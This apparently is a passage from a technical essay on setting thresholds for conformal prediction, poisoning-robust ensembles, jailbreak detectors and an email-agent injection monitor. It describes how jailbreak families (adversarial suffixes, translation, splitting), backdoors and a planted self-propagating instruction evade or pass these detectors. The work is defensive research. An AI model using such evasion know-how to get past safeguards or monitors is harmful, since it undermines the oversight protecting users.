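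The operator can check for robustness without the clean data. If no r_c changes to the calibration data at hand could alter a prediction set, then undoing the attacker's r_c changes could not alter it either, so clean data would have given the same set. A one-sided guarantee computed from the data at hand rules out the opposite change by the attacker. If no permitted change could remove a label from the set, the clean set contains all of its labels, so the attacker has not added any.

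### Partition, then vote

The method has five steps:

1. Split the training data into k_t parts. The sum of an image's pixel values determines its part, so adding or deleting one image does not move the others.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
3. Score each label by the share of classifiers that vote for it, then pass the shares through a softmax.
4. Split the calibration data into k_c parts in the same way and compute a threshold from each.
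5. Build a prediction set with each threshold and keep the labels that appear in enough of these sets.

The softmax prevents very large sets, probably because it breaks ties. Without it, every label with no votes scores zero. If more than a tenth of the calibration images have no votes for their true label, the threshold is also zero and every set contains every label. With the softmax and ten labels, a label with no votes scores 0.085 if the classifiers all vote for one other label and 0.089 if they split evenly between two others.

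The binomial distribution is used to set how many sets must contain a label for the method to keep it. Suppose there are ten calibration parts, and each set includes the true label with 90% probability, independently of the others. The true label appears in at least eight sets 93% of the time, but in at least nine only 74% of the time. The method therefore keeps a label if at least eight of the ten sets contain it.

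One altered calibration record can affect only one part. The table shows how many corrupted parts it takes to reverse the decision about a label.

| Sets containing the label, clean data | Decision | Corrupted parts needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Keep | 3 |
| 9 | Keep | 2 |
| 8 | Keep | 1 |
| 7 | Drop | 1 |
| 5 | Drop | 3 |
| 0 | Drop | 8 |

The vote therefore resists added labels better than removed ones. An alarm built this way would flag an input whenever at least three of its ten thresholds flagged it. An attacker could block an ordinary input that all ten thresholds accept by corrupting three parts, but would have to corrupt at least eight to get through with an attack that all ten catch.

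Training data is harder to protect. One altered training record can corrupt only one classifier, but that classifier votes on every calibration image and every new input, so the attacker can move both the scores and the thresholds. To check that a set cannot lose a label, Scholten and Günnemann compute the lowest score that r_t changed votes could give any label in the set, and the highest threshold that r_t changed votes could produce. The set is safe if that score reaches that threshold. The test is cautious because a real attacker may be unable to cause both at once.

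### Results on small photographs

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images for calibration, 9,000 for testing and a target coverage of 90%.

| Data under attack | Parts | Coverage | Average labels per set | Guaranteed share of sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 22 calibration | 90.2% | 0.94 | Over 93% cannot lose a label after 4 changes; over 87% cannot gain one after 15 |
| Training | 100 training | 90.7% | 3.18 | Over 34% cannot lose a label after 4 changes |
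| Both | 100 training, 40 calibration | 92% | 3.41 | Over 31% cannot lose a label after 3 changes to each |

With 22 calibration parts, a label must appear in 18 sets, so even a unanimous label is guaranteed to survive only four changes. The 93% also needs some care because the sets averaged 0.94 labels, so at least 6% of them were empty, and an empty set is coverage reliable by definition because it has no label to lose.

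The training guarantee is much harder to obtain. Even for four changes among 50,000 training images, less than one in 10,000, only about a third of the sets had a guarantee, and they were more than three times as large. The images were divided among 100 classifiers, so each learned from only about 500. Training all 100 took 2.4 hours, compared with 2.6 hours for one classifier trained on all the data.

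The loss was worse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels. Splitting its training data into ten parts reduced each classifier's accuracy from at least 70% to about 30%, and the average set grew to more than 42 labels. With 100 parts and classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, the average set shrank to about 18 labels, but the guarantee then covers only the data used for the final training.

### Fewer parts, or sturdier ones

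The training split comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which used it to protect predictions of a single label. The method guaranteed at least half of the test predictions against more than 500 added images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10.

Guarantees of this kind usually assume that altering one record gives an attacker complete control of a classifier. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many labels must be changed to flip each classifier's vote. With the training data divided into ten parts, the median correct prediction on CIFAR-10 could withstand 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data did better than the vote. These results suggest that dividing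 the data into very small parts is often unnecessary, but they cover only changed labels, and the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the vote to language models. The method can guarantee that some of an agent's tool calls would not change to a specified harmful one, even if an attacker altered up to 0.5% of the training data. In tests with backdoor attacks, the vote cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The method is slow because it runs many models for each answer.

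### Dividing 1,000 calibration records

Splitting the calibration data leaves fewer records for setting each threshold. The table compares three ways to use 1,000 records at an error rate of 10%. Its second row gives the standard deviation of the true error rate at a single threshold, calculated from the same Beta distribution that applies to small benign samples.

| | Undivided | 10 parts | 50 parts |
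|---|---|---|---|
| Average records per part | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Spread of one threshold's error rate | 0.9 points | 3.0 points | 6.3 points |
| Sets that must contain a label | 1 of 1 | 8 of 10 | 42 of 50 |
| Corrupted parts a unanimous label survives | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Fifty parts appear to give four times the protection of ten but need more records, because each part must have enough for an average guarantee: at least 9 at an error rate of 10%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. The guarantee against poisoning requires one more record for each change the attacker may make, because the attacker could delete records until too few remain to compute a threshold.

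Because the pixel sums assign images roughly at random, the parts vary in size. With an average of 20 records, the smallest of 50 parts would typically have about 11. At a 10% error rate, 11 records cover only two changes, although the vote could absorb eight. At 5%, some parts would almost certainly be too small to use, and at 1% all of them would be. Even ten parts are too many at 1%, because they average 100 records and some would have fewer than 99. Scholten and Günnemann likewise found that protection against added labels declined again when they used too many parts.

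The vote reduces the noise from small parts. In 100 trials with 10 and 20 parts, coverage varied widely for the individual sets but stayed close to 90% for the combined ones.

However, the proof that the combined sets reach 90% coverage on clean data has a gap. It treats the sets as independent, following an argument that *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) restricts to sets that estimate a fixed quantity. Prediction sets are all computed for the same new input, so if one threshold excludes the true label of a confusing image, the others probably will too.

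If the calibration data is split into ten parts of 100 records each, and each threshold is the tenth-lowest score in its part, the combined set would leave out the true label about 11.7% of the time instead of 10%. Scholten and Günnemann's formula seems to place each threshold one rank lower, which could explain why their measured coverage still reached 90%.

If nothing is known about how the sets depend on each other, the coverage guarantees are much weaker. A simple majority vote over sets with 90% coverage guarantees only 80% coverage, as Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove, and the eight-of-ten rule guarantees only 67%. The guarantees against poisoning are unaffected, because they depend only on how many votes an attacker could change.

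### A few forged records or many

Even an undivided calibration set can limit what a few altered records can do. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) uses the lowest threshold that the clean data could have given if the attacker altered at most k records. To allow for eight changed labels among 1,000 records, the method sets the threshold at the 92nd-lowest score instead of the 100th-lowest. If there was no attack, this lowers the error rate from 10% to about 9.2% and makes the sets slightly larger. The guarantee applies to average coverage, not to the set for each input, and does not allow for added or deleted records.

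The same counting can also guarantee that individual decisions don't change. Eight changed labels can move the threshold no lower than the original 92nd-lowest score and no higher than the 108th-lowest. Any label that scores outside this range keeps its place in or out of the set, and only about 1.6% of true labels should score inside it. If the calibration data is split into ten parts, no label in a set is guaranteed to stay there after eight changes. Splitting the calibration data therefore seems to remove more protection than it adds when the scoring model is fixed. This reasoning doesn't extend to the training data, because one altered record could change every score from a model trained on all of it.

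Neither approach protects against broad contamination. If 5% of 1,000 calibration records are hidden attacks, splitting the records into ten parts puts about five attacks in each. With 50 parts, about 32 contain at least one attack, far more than the eight that the vote can tolerate. Each part has roughly the same share of attacks as the whole set, so the thresholds tend to shift in the same direction and the vote does not correct the error. Cretu and colleagues' vote failed for the same reason when every time slice contained planted packets.

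When records are linked, one change can also affect several parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) adapts the vote to networks of connected records, so it has to count how many parts a single poisoned record can affect.

Splitting by source can help when most of the bad records come from a few contributors. In federated calibration, several organisations each send a summary of their calibration scores to a central server. *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes how malicious organisations can report false scores that make prediction ranges too narrow or too wide. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024) offers coverage guarantees when some organisations are malicious, however false their reports are. It assumes the server already knows how many records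 each organisation holds, so a malicious one cannot claim more records than it has.

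## Curated prompts against real user traffic: jailbreak detectors

Votes and cautious thresholds can limit what an attacker does to calibration data, but at best they recover the threshold that clean data would have given, which can also be wrong. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for jailbreak detectors on clean prompts from a published collection, then applied them to prompts from real users. The MTK detector flagged between 2.3 and 5.4 times as many harmless prompts as its budget allowed.

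### Five detectors and twelve kinds of jailbreak

Four of the detectors use signals from inside the language model that receives the prompt. MTK compares the new prompt with its 1,600 stored ones. The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations that the same 1,600 prompts produce. GradSafe calculates how a training step on the new prompt would change the model's parameters, and compares the result with those for known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect checks for activity associated with refusing a request. The fifth detector, a windowed perplexity filter, uses only the text. Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt HiddenDetect, and GradSafe for three of the models, so their results are not a fair ranking of the detectors.

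The study tested every detector on four open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of published jailbreaks. Two families, SAA and nanoGCG, add a string of characters found by automated search to the request. Others translate the request into Zulu, split it into innocent-looking pieces, or have another language model rewrite it until it works. Most families contain 500 prompts but one has only 19, and the averages weight every family equally.

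The curated calibration set was 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions that the software company Databricks published in 2023 for training language models. ToxicChat and WildChat contain prompts that real people typed into chatbots. Each supplied about 1,000 benign prompts for calibration and 500 for testing, with no overlap.

### Dolly thresholds on real prompts

MTK's false-positive rate on Llama-2 stayed close to the 5% budget on new Dolly prompts, so an operator who tested the threshold on more Dolly data would not have noticed a problem. The table shows how often the thresholds set on Dolly flagged benign ToxicChat prompts.

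| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs exceeded the budget, although HiddenDetect on Llama-3 exceeded it by only one prompt in 500. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged 1.6% of benign prompts but caught only 3.7% of attacks.

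With only 200 calibration prompts, some of the overshoot could be due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone would push the measured rate above about 9% only one time in twenty, but 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher. They also calibrated MTK on sets of ToxicChat prompts as small as the Dolly set and still got lower false-positive rates than with Dolly. A larger Dolly sample would therefore not have solved the problem.

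MTK and the probe give Dolly prompts lower scores than real ones. Part of the reason may be that 300 of the 800 benign prompts used to build both detectors also come from Dolly, so new Dolly prompts resemble them. Calibrating on Dolly then has some of the same problem as reusing the fitting data, even though no prompt appears in both sets. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity filter has no stored prompts and still overshot on every model.

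### What recalibration restored, and its cost

Calibrating MTK on ToxicChat lowered its false-positive rate on new ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Thresholds set on ToxicChat or WildChat also transferred to the other dataset better than thresholds set on Dolly did, though not exactly. But the new thresholds were nearly always higher, so more attacks got through.

| Language model | MTK, ToxicChat threshold: benign flagged | MTK, ToxicChat threshold: attacks caught | Linear probe, Dolly threshold: attacks caught | Linear probe, ToxicChat threshold: attacks caught |
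|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 5.4% | 57.0% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 3.2% | 74.2% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 4.8% | 60.8% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 4.2% | 55.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

MTK shows the same loss on the one family with a direct comparison. On Llama-2, its Dolly threshold caught 39 of 42 nanoGCG prompts, while its ToxicChat threshold caught 18. The earlier detection rates were higher because the thresholds flagged far more real users than the operator had agreed to, not because the detectors were better.

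The losses were also uneven. On Llama-2, MTK's detection of the SAA family jumped from 11.4% to 100% as its false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, a difference of 11 benign prompts out of 500. If an operator calibrated on 200 prompts from the right source, the true false-positive rate would reach 7.6% in roughly one draw in twenty, so sampling luck could decide whether the detector seemed to catch few SAA prompts or all of them. On Llama-3 the failure was more stable, and MTK caught 0.2% of SAA prompts.

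All the published SAA prompts make the same harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 more by combining the published strings with different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the strings, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%. The strings were designed to make a chatbot comply, but they also hid the requests from MTK. The much cruder perplexity filter caught every original SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at a 1% budget, but it caught only 12% to 25% of attacks on average at a 5% budget.

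Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and language model, 11 had a similar gap on at least one family of 50 or more prompts, with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%. Leaving out SAA reduces the count to nine, and the Zulu translations account for eight of those. At a 1% budget, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, and MTK on Llama-2 caught 12.5%.

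The attackers in this study submitted published prompts, knew nothing about the detectors and did not adapt to them, so a determined attacker would probably do better. But a prompt that gets past a detector does not always cause harm. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 chatbot answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only three gave help that someone could act on.

Recalibrating on the right kind of prompt can still leave many errors. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) fitted probes on openly harmful requests and ordinary instructions, then set each threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. The probes were tested on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, such as spreading a piece of malware and analysing it for an authorised investigation. Across five language models, the thresholds caught at least 94.3% of the harmful requests but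 also blocked 68.6% to 98.6% of the harmless ones. False alarms stayed low on XSTest, a standard set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

Schwarz then chose new thresholds using the pairs themselves. The average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still between 22.9% and 32.9%, because the scores of the two groups overlapped. Training on labelled pairs let the probes distinguish the groups again for the three models tested, so the probes had needed different training data as well as a different threshold.

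### Changing the stored examples

The stored examples affect MTK's scores directly. For each layer of the language model, MTK sorts all the examples by distance from the new prompt, then averages the positions of the nearest benign ones. If the six nearest examples are benign, malicious, benign, malicious, malicious and benign, the three benign ones are in positions 1, 3 and 6, and the average is 3.33. If no malicious examples were mixed in with those three, the average would be 2. An isolation forest then scores how unusual the sequence of layer averages is.

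An unusual sequence can still look benign. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer malicious examples near them than ordinary prompts did, so if they stood out at all, it was by looking unusually benign.

Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 600 malicious examples from one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. In the main experiment, the replacements resembled SAA attacks but did not overlap with the test prompts. In the control, the replacements were ordinary prompts from the same dataset. After each change, the researchers refitted the isolation forest and recalibrated the threshold to a 5% budget. The table gives averages over three reference sets.

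| Language model | SAA caught: original set | SAA caught: ordinary replacements | SAA caught: SAA-like replacements | Other families caught: original set | Other families caught: SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

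On Llama-3 and Vicuna, an operator who added examples of a known attack would have closed the gap completely but lost six or seven percentage points of detection on the other families. On Mistral, the same change slightly lowered detection of SAA and removed most of the protection against the other families. Recalibration holds the false-positive rate near the budget in every case, so the operator would have seen these losses only by measuring the detection rate for each family separately.

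When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the reference set at random and kept the test prompts fixed, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. MTK's published code sets one random seed per language model, which determines the examples MTK stores. Among about 50 seeds, the published one had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. On Mistral, MTK caught every SAA prompt with the published seed, compared with 30.3% with the median seed. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about how the seeds were chosen, and they caution that variation between reference sets was not always larger than the uncertainty from sampling test prompts.

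They also found formatting errors in three of the malicious prompts stored for Llama-2. These prompts often ranked close to SAA prompts, and across 50 random reference sets, the AUROC for SAA rose with the number of them in the set (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC. The errors had little effect on detection at the 5% budget, but they made the detector's ranking look better than it would have with correctly formatted examples. A curator who removed them would see the AUROC fall and might wrongly conclude that the cleaning had made the detector worse.

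Tehabsim and colleagues recommend testing a detector with several reference sets and auditing what each contains. They showed the effect of formatting errors on only one model, so the effect may be rare. But finding three bad records among 1,600 is manageable for a person, especially if the detector lists the stored examples that appear most often near attacks.

### An agent monitor and unfamiliar templates

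A threshold can also fail when the calibration and test data come from the same experiment. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) studied DonkeyRail, a monitor meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between email agents. It flags a reply that copies too much text from the emails the agent has retrieved. Xiao planted an instruction telling an agent to add seven to a ticket number and pass the instruction on. Xiao counted an attack as successful if the next two agents both added seven to new ticket numbers.

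For calibration, Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies from each of two language models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol. Some only acknowledged a message, while others paraphrased it, quoted it or reused it as a template, as the user had asked. The threshold was just above the fourth-highest score, which allows at most three false alarms, but there were none for either model. This means that at least the four highest scores were exactly equal, which is likely when several replies copy their source almost word for word.

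The test set had another 192 legitimate replies per model. They covered the same four tasks, but with new wording for the requests and new formats for the source emails. The monitor flagged 15 of Luna's replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%). In an earlier experiment where calibration and test requests shared the same templates, the calibrated threshold produced no false alarms.

The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 request templates. If an operator treats the replies as independent, zero alarms suggests a true alarm rate below 1.5% at 95% confidence. Counting templates instead, as Gao did for web agents, raises that limit to 11.7%. Luna's result would fit within the higher limit, but Sol's would not. With eight replies per template, Sol's 69 alarms must have come from at least nine of the 24 new templates. The new wording or the new email formats must have raised the scores, but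 Xiao changed both at once and can't tell which was responsible.

At the higher, calibrated threshold, DonkeyRail also caught only one of Luna's 19 successful attacks, down from 11 at the default threshold. But the default threshold flagged 70 of the 192 legitimate replies, including every one that correctly completed a quotation or template task. More templates would have given a more accurate estimate of the false-positive rate, but copying would still be a poor sign of an attack when users ask for copied text.

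### How developers set the thresholds of deployed safeguards

Some companies have published how they choose thresholds for their own products. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the answer. The researchers tried combinations of the two thresholds and kept the one that caught the most known jailbreaks within three limits. The system could flag at most 5% of single-turn WildChat queries. It could raise the false positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations and 5 points on a set of harmless prompts that chatbots often refuse. The researchers then checked 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's chatbot. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 points, a net 19 conversations, so the true increase was probably between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

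Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used a much stricter target for later versions, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set thresholds so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's live traffic, one version refused 0.073% and another 0.038%. Thresholds set on one company's users thus produced fewer refusals than planned on another's, whereas the Dolly thresholds had produced several times too many. One possible reason is that WildChat contains real conversations. Another is that a classifier for a narrow topic may rarely score ordinary requests near its threshold.

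The production version works in two stages. A probe that needs little compute checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier that needs more. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system for a month on live traffic in a shadow deployment, which records what a safeguard would have blocked without blocking it. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries. That figure includes real attacks as well as false alarms, so it is roughly an upper limit on the false-positive rate. An overall rate can also obscure differences between users. At the same 0.1% target on WildChat, their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did.

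In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google's researchers deliberately set and tested thresholds on different kinds of traffic. They trained probes on prompts from one Google product, chose thresholds using non-coding prompts from another, and tested on coding prompts. In the weighted sum they used to set the threshold, false alarms on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as missed attacks.

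Some of the probes failed badly on very long prompts, which were absent from the data used to choose the thresholds. One design flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts but 82.1% of harmless prompts that included whole code repositories, most of them over 900,000 tokens long. It bases its score on the highest-scoring tokens, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain a misleading one. Another design flagged none of the long harmless prompts but missed 87.9% of long attacks. The probe the researchers selected for further tests flagged 0.7% of the short harmless prompts and 1.2% of the long ones, although its training included no long prompts either. Using a better probe avoided a problem that would otherwise have required new calibration data.

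Public information about more recent safeguards is less precise. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had tuned the model's classifiers cautiously and that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most flagged requests went to a less capable model instead of being refused. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the classifiers block even though the company knows most are harmless. Anthropic says it can adjust this margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. These announcements do not state a false-positive budget or name the data used to set the thresholds.

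Anthropic has changed its classifiers in response to both a jailbreak and pressure from users. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. User pressure led it to reduce interventions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the biology classifier's rules with expert advice, used them to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. Interventions on biology questions fell by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity.

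Both updates changed the scoring model, so they were more than recalibration. An 85% fall in interventions is hard to interpret without a miss rate, because raising the old classifier's threshold would also have reduced interventions. Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that better separates harmless questions from risky ones. That is plausible given the retraining, but Anthropic published no detection rates from before and after. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable. It reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more frequent interventions than for Opus 5.

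### Real traffic with attacks in it

Dolly's failure suggests calibrating on live traffic instead, but that traffic contains attacks, and not all of them are labelled. WildChat's benign labels came from an automated process, so some of the "false positives" on it may have been real attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues removed prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak and found little change, but that check would miss subtle attacks.

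Whether attacks in the calibration data matter more than benign prompts from the wrong source depends on the false-positive budget. If 1% of the calibration prompts are attacks that outscore every benign prompt, a 5% budget gives a false-positive rate of about 4%. That error is small compared with the 11.6% to 27.2% that MTK reached with clean prompts from the wrong source, so real traffic, even unlabelled, is usually the better choice at a 5% budget. Attacks in the calibration data matter more at a 0.1% budget, because just over 100 such attacks among 100,000 prompts would push the threshold up among the attack scores.

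An attacker could easily send 100 prompts, much as spammers wrote part of SpamBayes' training mail. Using at most one conversation per account would make this harder and stop a single heavy user from counting as hundreds of independent examples. A person can then label the highest-scoring records, as in Bashari and colleagues' method.

Human review requires keeping the traffic, which reduces users' privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says the data will help find attacks spread over many requests and reduce false positives, and that it will not train new Claude models on the data.

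Software can narrow down what people need to read. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after answering. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. However, these detection rates measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so an attack that both fail to detect does not count as a miss.

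An operator could use such ratings to clean a calibration set, but deleting every flagged conversation would probably lower the threshold too far, just as deleting the highest scores without review does. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were harmful, the method would flag about 78 of them along with 999 harmless ones. A reviewer would need several days to read all 1,077, but could then remove most of the attacks and keep the unusual benign prompts.
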